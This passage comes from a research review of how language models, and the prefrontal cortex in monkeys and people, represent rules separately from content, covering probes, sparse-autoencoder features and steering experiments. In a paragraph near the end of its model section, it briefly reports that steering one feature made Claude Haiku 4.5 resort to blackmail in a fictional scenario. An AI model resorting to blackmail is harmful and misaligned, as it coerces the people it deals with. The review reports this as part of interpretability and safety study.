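A simple calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the difference between the average successful state and the average failed state for rule *k* is *g* + *s*ₖ, where *g* is the same for every rule and *s*ₖ is specific to one. Let all these parts be at right angles, let every *s*ₖ have the same length *s*, and let a probe trained on *n* rules learn the average difference. The cosine between the probe and the difference for a new rule is then

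α = *g*² / [√(*g*² + *s*²/*n*) · √(*g*² + *s*²)]

where *g* now stands for the length of the shared part. If the specific part is three times as long as the shared one, α is 0.18 after training on four rules. With equal noise in all directions, a new rule on which its own probe would reach an AUROC of 0.80 gives the transferred probe only 0.56. That is the top of the range Heo and colleagues found, so their five-rule result is compatible with a real but minor shared component.

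Training on more rules helps because the parts specific to each rule average out. With 24 training rules, α rises to 0.27 and the AUROC to 0.59. The failure on 25 rules is therefore stronger evidence than the failure on five, though an AUROC of 0.59 would still be easy to miss in a small test. The results count against a dominant signal that one probe could use to monitor every instruction, but a faint one could still exist.

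A successful probe has the opposite limitation, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied unstated requirements, such as the fact that a trip to a car wash requires taking the car. Probes detected whether the requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then took the last-token state from a prompt that stated the requirement and patched it into a prompt that left the requirement implicit. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, where the probe was nearly as accurate, it had almost no effect. The GPT-OSS-20B result covers only one layer and one token, so the model may still use the information elsewhere.

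### Source, routing and execution

Interventions on a model's weights can test for shared machinery without relying on a probe for success. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They copied the weights of one attention head or one neuron, the basic unit of a feed-forward layer, from the post-trained model into the base model. Then they measured how far the copy moved the base model's state towards the vector for a rule, which they had extracted by Stolfo and colleagues' method. The score for a component is

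(similarity after the copy − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the post-trained model − similarity in the base model)

averaged over prompts. A score of 1 means that the copy closes the whole gap. For comparison, they also copied a component's activations from the post-trained model while leaving the base model's weights alone.

The two methods found different parts of the model. For the rule "answer entirely in capital letters", copying activations singled out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights singled out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

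Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the rule's signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons execute it by changing the words the model writes. Tracing back from the 20 most important heads supports the link between the first two stages. On average across six rules, about 35% of the neurons that appeared to supply a head had also been picked out by weight copying. This account concerns what post-training changes, so it doesn't show where a base model stores any abilities it already has.

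The same three-stage arrangement appeared for all six rules, which included avoiding commas, adding a title and putting the answer in quotation marks. But the most important heads and neurons for one rule overlapped little with those for another. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one rule, performance usually recovered most on that rule and only partly on the others. The rules share the order of the stages and some components, which is compatible with Rocchetti and Ferrara's picture of overlapping skills.

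The six rules are a favourable sample. Sun and colleagues chose them because the other rules in IFEval gave vectors too weak for the analysis. It is not yet known whether the same three stages exist for those other rules.

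## Sparse-autoencoder features that respond to instructions

For function vectors, instruction vectors and compliance probes, the researcher chooses a rule and sorts prompts by it. The method then returns a direction that fits the sorting, whether or not the model treats the rule as a unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no such labels. It rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. If one feature were active whenever a prompt asked for JSON and inactive otherwise, that would be evidence that the model itself represents the rule as a unit, because the SAE was trained without labels for that rule.

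### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a vector *x* into a list *f* of activations, one for each feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the list:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The function σ sets every value below a threshold to zero, and each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* on vectors from a large body of text, to minimise

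‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, so λ sets how much each additional one adds to the loss. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead.

Suppose a model's states have two numbers and the SAE has three features: "JSON" at (1,0), "football" at (0,1) and "music" at (0,−1). A request for football facts in JSON produces the state (3,2). The encoder compares this state with each direction and gets 3, 2 and −2, and σ turns the −2 into zero. The decoder rebuilds the state as 3·(1,0) + 2·(0,1) = (3,2). A request for music facts in JSON produces (3,−2). The JSON activation is again 3, but "music" is active at 2 instead of "football". Three features fit into two numbers here because football and music are never active together. Real SAEs do the same at a larger scale. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,000 features for the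 2,304 numbers in each state.

The JSON feature in this example is content-independent, but training doesn't guarantee this. One feature for "football in JSON" and another for "music in JSON" would reconstruct the two states equally well with only one active feature each, which would lower the sparsity penalty. The dictionary's limited size discourages such combinations, because a feature for every pairing of rule and topic would take up far more of it than one feature for each rule and one for each topic. An SAE might still merge a rule with a frequent topic when the model represents them separately, so failing to find a pure rule feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks an abstract rule.

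### Fifteen features for one instruction

*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for instruction features in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. The five instructions were to translate a sentence into French, English or Chinese, to summarise it, and to include a given keyword. Each instruction had six wordings, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. The content was sentences in 15 languages.

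They recorded which features were active at the last token of each prompt, with and without the instruction. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of the *N* = 800 pairs in which the instruction switches it on:

*C*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[feature *j* is active with the instruction and silent without it]

A feature that activates in 720 of the 800 pairs scores 0.9. He and colleagues took the 15 highest-scoring features, multiplied each one's direction by its average activation, and added the sum to the model's state on a sentence with no instruction. This sum leaves out any changes the instruction causes outside the chosen features, which Stolfo and colleagues' difference-in-means vector includes.

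GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs. Strict accuracy is the share that fully carried out the instruction. Loose accuracy also includes outputs that contain words from the instruction without carrying it out. Strict accuracy was 14% and loose accuracy 47% when the instruction came before the content. They rose to 23% and 64% when the instruction came after the content, which makes the last token part of the instruction. He et al. report strict accuracy above 30% across the translation, keyword and summary tasks, with loose accuracy only slightly below that of a written instruction.

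The loose scores overstate how well the method works. With the instruction last, 41% of outputs received only loose credit, meaning they mentioned the task without doing it. A model steered towards French was given an English sentence about a divorce and wrote "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French." Another, steered to include the word "Sunday", asked for more information so that it could include Sunday.

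The layer that He and colleagues steered helps to explain this. Their method worked best at the last layer. One layer earlier, loose accuracy for French fell from 0.64 to 0.33, and at still earlier layers the model mostly produced repetitive text. After the last layer, a transformer only converts the state into word probabilities, and later tokens cannot attend to that layer's output. A vector added there can make "French" or "translation" a more likely next word, but no later layers remain in which it could trigger a translation procedure. When the model did translate, the most likely reason is that its first few words steered the rest. An opening in French, or one such as "The French translation is", works much like a written instruction once it is part of the text.

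By contrast, Todd and colleagues' function vectors had little effect in late layers, so SAIF's features seem to belong to a different stage, where the model selects words.

### Why one feature was not enough

When He and colleagues steered with a single feature, accuracy was zero for every feature they tried. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15, and fell as the number approached 30. They conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts, which fits the features they found. For the French instruction, one feature promotes "French" and "France" and another promotes "language" and "Speaking", while the fifteenth promotes fragments of computer code.

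A simpler explanation is that one feature changed the state much less than 15 did, because each was added at its usual activation. Scaling a single feature up until it was as large as the whole sum would distinguish between the two explanations.

He and colleagues also point to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with tasks such as changing the sentiment of a text. They replaced the lower half of the top 100 features with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the random sets steered better than the original. Adding close neighbours of the best features raised the success rate of SAIF's selection method by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Splitting therefore accounts for a little of what the selection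 misses on these tasks. It is also a product of the SAE's dictionary, and some work from late 2026, such as Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to analysing individual neurons.

He and colleagues used the six wordings because, they say, a vector from one repeated wording barely works for a paraphrase. They give no success rates, and it is hard to tell what they measured, since the sentences they steered contain no instruction to paraphrase. If the claim holds, such a vector depends on the wording of the instruction. Using six wordings solves only part of this problem, because all six versions of the French instruction mention French and translation in some language, so a feature for the topic of French would respond to every one of them.

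### A command or a topic

One of the 15 features for "Translate the sentence to French" evidently responds to languages and translation as a subject, and activates on a translation request because the request mentions translation. He et al. list texts that activate it most strongly, and none of them is an instruction to translate. They include a citation of a book translated from Russian, a report of a speech translated from Yiddish into Hebrew, advice on setting a games console to English, and a remark by someone who speaks English but worries about it.

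SAIF's comparison could not have distinguished a response to a command from a response to its vocabulary, because its prompts either contain an instruction or lack one, so the two always appear together. A better comparison would set "Translate this sentence into French" against "She translated this sentence into French", or against the same command inside a text the model is supposed to summarise. A feature that distinguishes instructions to follow from text to work on would respond to the first prompt but not to the others.

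### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Experiments with worked examples have found features that do more than register a topic. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, took task vectors from prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" in Gemma 1 2B and rewrote them as SAE features. Feeding a task vector directly into the SAE gave more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant, partly because an average over prompts doesn't resemble any single state the SAE was trained on. They therefore treated the feature weights θ as adjustable and minimised

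*L*(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

where *L* is the model's error on the task when steered by the weighted features, and the second term pushes weights towards zero. This removed about 70% of the features with little or no loss of effect.

Kharlapenko and colleagues call some of the remaining features task-execution features. In prompts with examples, 90% of these features' activation fell on the arrows, just before each answer. In ordinary prose, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears. The researchers then searched for other influential features and found task-detection features, which activate when a pair has just completed the task. These had 97% of their activation on the answers in the examples.

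Removing a task's detection feature, with attention patterns held fixed, usually weakened its execution feature substantially. The effect was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into their "-ing" forms. For most tasks, these results show part of how the model gets from examples to a rule. In the antonym task, for example, detection features mark "cold" as the opposite of "hot", attention heads carry this forward, and an execution feature at the last arrow prepares the model to produce an opposite. This account is incomplete, since recovering 60% of the model's performance took about 500 combinations of feature and token type, and the search left out the first ten of the 18 layers.

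The optimiser had selected the execution features for their effect on a task, so we would expect them to improve it. It is more informative that most of them improved only one task when Kharlapenko and colleagues added them one at a time. Several translation tasks shared a general translation feature, with the language encoded separately, so the translation rule seems to have reusable parts.

A single execution feature, added around two thirds of the way through the model, can produce part of the effect of a whole task vector, which also limits the finding that one feature is never enough. The test was easier than SAIF's because it measured how much more likely short answers became, not whether the model wrote a complete translation. But later layers could still process the feature, which was impossible in SAIF's best setting.

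An execution feature doesn't quite represent a command either, because it can respond to "hot and cold", which contains no instruction. It is more accurately described as a prediction that an opposite comes next, which an instruction, a list of examples or a familiar phrase could each produce. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test written instructions. But Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads produce words that name the task after both instructions and examples, so the two kinds of prompt would plausibly activate some of the same features.

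### An antonym request in three parts

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompts closer to a written request. It examined how the model completes a sentence like *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. The study used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward layers from their input. Because transcoder features replace the layers' own computation, researchers can trace which features activate which others.

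They found separate groups of features for the operation, the word and the language, and replaced each group with its counterpart from another prompt.

| Part | Where its features are | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Final token, middle layers | Antonym features with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | The word "small", early layers | "Small" features with "hot" features | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
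| Language | Final token, first layers | One language's features with another's | The answer in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This would be expected if the code is additive, and it shows more directly than most experiments with extracted vectors that the features are independent of form across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise changed a model's output language by editing a small set of features.

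The demonstration covers very few cases, though. The researchers changed the operation only for "small" and the word only to "hot", so the tests vary mostly in language, not content. The synonym features also needed about four times their normal activation before the answer changed, and the researchers used six times, which suggests that these features are only part of what represents the operation. The three languages aren't equal, since English acts as a default output. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three.

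Another important limitation is that the study identifies a reusable state for "antonym" without showing how the model uses it to get from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to work mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which transcoders of feed-forward layers don't capture. A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found more shared features in the last sentence than in the first. If the shared representation builds up as the model reads, a one-line instruction may be represented in a less language-independent way than a long passage.

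### The dispute over steering with features

SAE features steered models less well than simple alternatives in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. In each test, a steered model answers an ordinary request while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on how well it meets the request and on how well it includes the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. If features are the model's real units, adding one should change behaviour at least as cleanly as a vector that researchers compute from labelled prompts, and the AxBench results seemed to show that it doesn't.

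Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the choice of features. Researchers usually pick features by the texts that activate them, but these input features may have little effect on the output. In Gemma 2, a feature that responds to the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature for "hair" in a later layer added hair to otherwise coherent sentences. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an output score, which measures how much amplifying it after the neutral words "In my experience," raises the probability of the words its direction favours. Few features scored high as both input and output features. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, while features in the middle layers scored low on both.

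The table shows AxBench scores for the post-trained Gemma 2 9B. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

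Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, only part of which comes from selecting output features. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than AxBench's. Filtering then raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a similar level with a different method. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the closest matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting, and the output score contributed only modestly. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with AxBench's usual labels, so part of the gain probably comes from simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does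 than for running a product.

By 2026, the general claim that SAE features steer badly no longer held, but this bears only indirectly on rules. AxBench's concepts are mostly topics, and a feature can bring baseball into an answer by making baseball words more likely. An antonym feature has no fixed set of words to make more likely, since it should lead to "cold" after "hot" and to "small" after "big". It might have no visible effect after "In my experience,". A filter based on the output score would tend to discard such a feature. The scores are also lowest in the middle layers, where Kharlapenko and colleagues and Anthropic found their features for operations.

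A feature's connections to later features may help predict its effect better than the texts that activate it do alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to "green" in similar texts and make similar words more likely. Suppressing one changed Claude's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on the answer. The second feature fed into features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green. In ten such groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by their likely effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the effective feature's average rank was 0.457 when Opus was given only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.381 when it was also given the connections.

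In a preliminary safety test, the same method separated features for describing a desperate act from a feature for acting on desperation. Only the second kind made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. A feature that responds to the word "translate" needs the same check, because it may feed into features for discussing translation or into features for translating.

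## Rule coding in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists were studying whether the brain represents rules separately from the things they apply to long before anyone studied this in language models. They have focused on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, because people with damage there have trouble following rules, especially when the rules change.

### Task sets

Suppose a person sees the digit 7 and has to press one of two keys. In one task the keys mean "odd" and "even", and in another they mean "below five" and "above five". The right key depends on the task as well as the digit, so the person has to be ready for one task or the other. Psychologists call this readiness a task set.

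People respond more slowly and make more errors just after a task changes than when it repeats, a difference known as the switch cost. Zhu and Han (2022), in *The Higher, More Complicated*, review two explanations. The previous task set may still be active and interfere with the new one, or the brain may need time to set up the new one. Either way, something that isn't tied to a particular digit seems to persist from one trial to the next. In many experiments, though, the cue repeats whenever the task does, so part of the benefit could come from seeing the same cue twice.

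### A rule as a bias on other processing

The best-known theory of how a task set works grew out of a model of the Stroop effect. People are slower to name the ink colour when the word GREEN is printed in red, but the ink colour makes no difference when they read the word aloud. Psychologists used to explain this by calling reading automatic and colour naming controlled.

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, argued that automatic and controlled processes differ in degree. They pointed to an experiment in which people learned to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. After 288 practice trials, a conflicting ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name did not interfere with naming the colour, so colour naming counted as automatic by the usual criteria. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed.

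In their model, one pathway runs from ink colours to spoken responses and another runs from written words to the same responses. The word pathway is stronger because people have practised reading far more than naming colours. Attention adds input to every unit in one pathway, which makes those units more responsive.

In an example with invented numbers, a unit's output is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is its total input and equals −4 at rest. A colour adds 2 to its unit's input, and a word adds 3. Without a task set, the colour raises its unit's output from 0.02 to 0.12, and the word raises the word unit's output from 0.02 to 0.27, so the word has the stronger effect. If a task set adds 4 to the input of every unit in the colour pathway, the colour raises its unit's output from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for the word. The word still contributes, which slows the response.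 If the extra input goes to the word pathway instead, the word's gain is 0.45 and the colour's is only 0.10, so the colour barely interferes.

The extra input is the same whether the ink is red, green or blue. It is a very simple content-independent rule, because it determines only which pathway supplies the answer and carries no information about the answer itself.

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed that prefrontal neurons stay active to represent a goal and the means of achieving it, and that this activity biases the competition between pathways in the rest of the brain. In their example, a visitor to England is about to cross a street and would habitually look left. Prefrontal activity that represents being in England supports the weaker pathway, which leads to looking right. If that activity fades, the visitor looks left again.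 With enough practice, looking right becomes a habit and no longer needs the prefrontal cortex.

The theory requires prefrontal activity to withstand distraction until the goal is reached, but to change when the goal changes. It also predicts that prefrontal damage will impair people most when a rule competes with a stronger habit or changes often. Miller and Cohen cite evidence for both cases. Patients with frontal damage do badly on the Stroop task, particularly when the instructions change frequently. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct rule changes periodically. Patients with prefrontal damage learn the first rule without much difficulty but fail to adapt when it changes.

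The theory allows a rule to have different neural codes for different stimuli. A bias signal could come from neurons that represent "look right" in general or from neurons that represent the specific situation "at a kerb in England". Distinguishing between these possibilities requires neural recordings.

### Neurons that follow the rule

Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, trained two monkeys to apply two rules to pairs of pictures. A monkey held a lever while it saw one picture and then, after a 1.5-second delay, another. Under the "match" rule it had to release the lever if the pictures were the same, and under the "nonmatch" rule if they were different. A cue shown with the first picture indicated the rule for that trial.

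Each rule had two cues from different senses. For one monkey, a drop of juice or a blue background meant "match", and no juice or a green background meant "nonmatch". A neuron that represented the rule would respond the same way to both "match" cues, unlike a neuron that responded to juice. The design therefore tested whether rule coding was independent of the cue's form as well as of content.

The monkeys got 92% and 84% of trials right. The first time they saw a new picture, they were right 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so they had learned more than a list of responses to familiar pictures. In *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013) found broader transfer in two monkeys that had learned to choose a different object from the one they chose last time. These monkeys applied the same rule to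 places within their first session with places.

Wallis and colleagues recorded 492 prefrontal neurons. In 200 of them (41%), activity depended on the rule and showed no significant interaction with the cue or the picture. About half of these were more active under the "match" rule and half under the "nonmatch" rule. The activity could not reflect a planned movement, because the monkey did not know whether to release the lever until the second picture appeared. Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, since error rates under the two rules differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Another 167 neurons (34%) responded to a particular combination of cue and rule, and 70 (14%) responded to the picture.

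A stricter test compared each neuron's responses to all four cues. Of the 91 neurons that grouped the cues consistently, 69 grouped them by rule and 15 by sense. The evidence that these neurons ignore the form of the cue is therefore strong, but it covers only two rules and four pictures per recording session.

Wallis and Miller (2003), in *From rule to response*, recorded neurons that coded the two rules in both the prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. The coding was more common, stronger and earlier in the premotor cortex. This fits poorly with the idea that the rule starts in the prefrontal cortex and biases processing elsewhere. However, the monkeys had practised these rules for many thousands of trials, and the biasing theory predicts that behaviour depends less on the prefrontal cortex as it becomes well practised.

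In these experiments, a cue signalled the rule on every trial. *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions* (Mansouri, Rosa and Atapour, 2015) summarises recordings that Farshad Mansouri and colleagues made without such a cue. Their monkeys did a version of the card sorting test, matching a sample to one of three items by colour or by shape. The rule changed without notice once a monkey reached 85% correct, so the monkey had to work out the new rule from rewards and error signals and remember it from trial to trial. About 30% of neurons in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobe, represented the rule, including between trials, when the monkey had nothing to apply it to.

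These neurons still encoded the correct rule on trials where the monkey sorted by the wrong one, so a monkey's brain can represent a rule that the monkey does not follow. Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the monkey's attention lapsed on those trials, or that the decision process could not use the remembered rule.

They also found that the memory was fragile, since a free reward or a simple extra task between trials reduced healthy monkeys' performance to chance. This fits poorly with the requirement that prefrontal activity withstand distraction. That requirement may hold only while the monkey is engaged in a trial, or when a cue can restore the rule.

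Drugs can also help separate a rule from the action it leads to. *Neuromodulation of Prefrontal Cortex in Non-Human Primates by Dopaminergic Receptors* (Vijayraghavan, Major and Everling, 2017) reviews experiments in which monkeys had to look either towards a target or away from it. Releasing tiny amounts of drugs next to prefrontal neurons affected their coding of the rule and their activity during the eye movement differently, depending on which dopamine receptors the drug acted on. The doses were probably too small and local to change the monkeys' behaviour much, so these experiments don't show that the monkeys relied on the affected neurons.

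### What damage shows

Lesions can test whether an animal needs a brain region for a task. In monkeys, damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes) or the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface) impaired performance on the card sorting task. According to Mansouri and colleagues, with a longer gap between trials, monkeys with dorsolateral lesions fell to chance, while those with either of the other lesions stayed above it. The dorsolateral region therefore seems particularly important for keeping an uncued rule in mind.

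It seems less important for learning a rule. La Camera, Bouret and Richmond (2018), in *Contributions of Lateral and Orbital Frontal Regions to Abstract Rule Acquisition*, compared three monkeys with lateral prefrontal lesions, three with orbitofrontal lesions and three with none. Each trial showed two pictures in sequence. Completing the trial earned juice if the pictures matched and led to a wait of six to eight seconds if they differed. Monkeys tend to abandon a trial when they expect a wait, so the researchers could tell from their choices whether they had learned the rule. Once the monkeys had learned it, the researchers reversed it.

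Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions learned and reversed the rule more slowly than the controls. Monkeys with lateral lesions learned it at a normal speed but reversed it slowly. Neither group had trouble learning or reversing a simpler rule, in which one particular picture predicted juice and another predicted a wait, so the lesions affected the use of "same" and "different" rather than learning in general.

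These results are compatible with the biasing theory because the rule stayed the same for many sessions, so the monkeys could have stored it in lasting connections instead of keeping it active. The results are still evidence against the idea that only the lateral prefrontal cortex can represent an abstract rule, but the groups were small. The controls were also new to experiments of this kind, whereas the monkeys with lateral lesions had already done several tasks, including a version of card sorting. That experience could have hidden a difficulty in learning the rule.

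### Why neurons mix rules with stimuli

A pure rule code can't produce the right action by itself. In the lever task, the monkey should release the lever if the rule is "match" and the pictures are the same, or if the rule is "nonmatch" and they differ. Let *r* be 1 for "match" and 0 for "nonmatch", and let *s* be 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". Suppose that some neurons code only *r*, others code only *s*, and a neuron further on triggers the release when a weighted sum of their activity exceeds a threshold:

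*w*₁*r* + *w*₂*s* > θ

The release must happen when *r* and *s* are both 0, so θ has to be negative. It must not happen when only one of them is 1, so neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ can exceed θ. Their sum is then at most 2θ, which is below θ because θ is negative. But the release must also happen when both are 1, which requires the sum to exceed θ, so no choice of weights works.

The problem disappears if another neuron is active only when the rule is "match" and the pictures are the same. Its activity then equals the product *rs*, and the condition −*r* − *s* + 2*rs* > −½ is true in exactly the two cases where the monkey should release the lever. A neuron like this has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to one variable depends on another. A neuron that only added the two variables would not help, because its output would be another weighted sum.

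Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, showed that prefrontal neurons have mixed selectivity and that it is useful. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects and use them in one of two memory tasks. Many neurons responded to mixtures of the task and the objects. After the researchers removed each neuron's overall preference for some aspect of the situation, they could still decode that aspect from the population. This is possible because a neuron with no overall preference for either task may prefer the first task for one object and the second task for another, so researchers can decode the task from a group of neurons with different patterns.

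Mixing also raises the dimensionality of the code, which is roughly the number of independent ways the population's activity varies across conditions. Higher dimensionality lets a simple weighted sum of the same neurons' activity produce more different responses. The dimensionality collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes. This correlation links the mixtures to behaviour but doesn't prove that losing them caused the mistakes.

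The amount of mixing is still unclear. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions, though more in the prefrontal cortex. Even a small amount could matter, because nonlinear parts of neurons' responses can add up across a population. Bernardi and colleagues point out that these parts are easy to miss in a single neuron, where the linear part usually dominates. Similarly, some of the 41% of neurons that Wallis and colleagues classed as coding the rule alone may have small interactions that did not reach statistical significance.

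Mixing also makes generalization harder. A fully conjunctive code would not carry a rule over from old pictures to new ones, yet monkeys do apply rules to new pictures.

### Measuring how abstract a code is

Bernardi and colleagues asked whether one population of neurons can have the advantages of both formats. Their monkeys saw one of four pictures on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two pictures, the correct action earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every picture switched without warning. The monkeys alternated between two contexts this way, each a task set covering all four pictures. After experiencing the switch on one picture, they performed above chance on pictures they had not yet seen since the switch.

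The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Each of the eight conditions paired one of two contexts with one of four pictures. Ordinary decoding trains and tests a classifier on all eight conditions. To measure abstraction, the researchers trained the classifier on some conditions and tested it on the rest. They averaged its scores over all ways of choosing the held-out conditions and called the result cross-condition generalization performance, for which chance is 0.5.

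A second measure, shattering dimensionality, captures flexibility. It is a linear classifier's average accuracy over all 35 ways of dividing eight conditions into two groups of four, one of which is the division by context.

Just before a picture appeared, the code for context generalised across conditions in all three regions. These conditions were those of the previous trial, since the next picture was still unknown. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75, higher than if the neurons had simply added independent codes for context, reward and action. The codes were therefore both abstract and high-dimensional.

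A small example shows how this is possible. Let *r* be +1 or −1 for the rule, let *v* be +1 or −1 for the kind of stimulus, and let the population's state be (*r*, *v*, *hrv*). When *h* is 0, the four states form a flat square and the code is purely additive. When *h* is ½, one pair of opposite corners moves above the plane and the other pair moves below it. A classifier trained to read the rule on stimuli with *v* = +1 learns the direction (1, 0, ½), along which those states score 1¼ and −1¼. The states with *v* = −1 score ¾ and −¾, so the classifier still gets them right, but with less room for noise. The third number also separates the combinations that call for different actions in the lever task, which is impossible in the flat square.

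As *h* grows, those combinations become easier to decode and the rule generalises less well. The code gradually becomes less abstract until, at *h* = 1, the classifier is at chance on the new stimuli.

In the brain, the context code also changes within a trial. In the second after the picture appeared, a classifier could still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but its cross-condition score fell to chance. Shattering dimensionality rose to almost 0.9. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons were combining context with picture to choose an action, which requires nonlinear mixing in this task, as in the lever task. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they could not isolate the moment of decision. Even so, whether the prefrontal cortex has an abstract rule code can depend on when researchers measure it.

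On trials that ended in errors, cross-condition scores for context were significantly lower, by 0.07 in both frontal regions and 0.11 in the hippocampus. Ordinary decoding of context did not drop significantly, but in the frontal regions its average accuracy fell by almost as much, 0.05 to 0.06, and the estimates were about three times as noisy. The frontal data therefore can't show whether errors come from a loss of abstract format or a loss of information about the context. The monkeys had also practised all eight conditions, so the held-out conditions were new only to the classifier.

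The result of applying a rule can also become abstract. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers in detail, together with their order. The decision "same" or "different" then appeared in a simpler code that did not depend on the numbers and generalised to new pairs.

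### Abstract task structure in people

The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study had met every condition before. *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (Vaidya, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested people on combinations they had never been trained on. Participants saw pictures from categories such as hands or foods beneath a background scene and decided whether to "sell" each one. The scene and the category together determined whether selling was likely to win or lose. The nine scenes fell into three hidden groups, and scenes in the same group gave each category the same value.

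Participants first learned the values of three categories in all nine scenes, which made it possible to discover how the scenes were grouped. Next they learned three new categories in only one scene from each group. Finally, they judged the new categories in the other six scenes without any feedback. The 16 people who went on to be scanned were right 96% of the time from the first trial. Their first responses took about four seconds and later ones just over one second, so they seem to have worked out the answer when they needed it.

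They also kept using the groups afterwards. When the scene changed from one trial to the next, they responded more slowly if the new scene belonged to a different group. Cue repetition can't explain this switch cost, because the scene changed whether or not the group did. A model with an explicit representation of the groups fitted the response times better than models in which people link scenes directly through shared values, and it was the best of four models for 12 of the 16 participants.

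Using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, Vaidya and colleagues found this structure in the left mid-lateral prefrontal cortex and in two parietal regions further back, the precuneus and the inferior parietal cortex. They had expected to find it particularly in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus. The scanned participants were a selected group, since only 48% of people passed the first session's accuracy test. Imaging pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't show whether single neurons code the groups purely or in mixtures.

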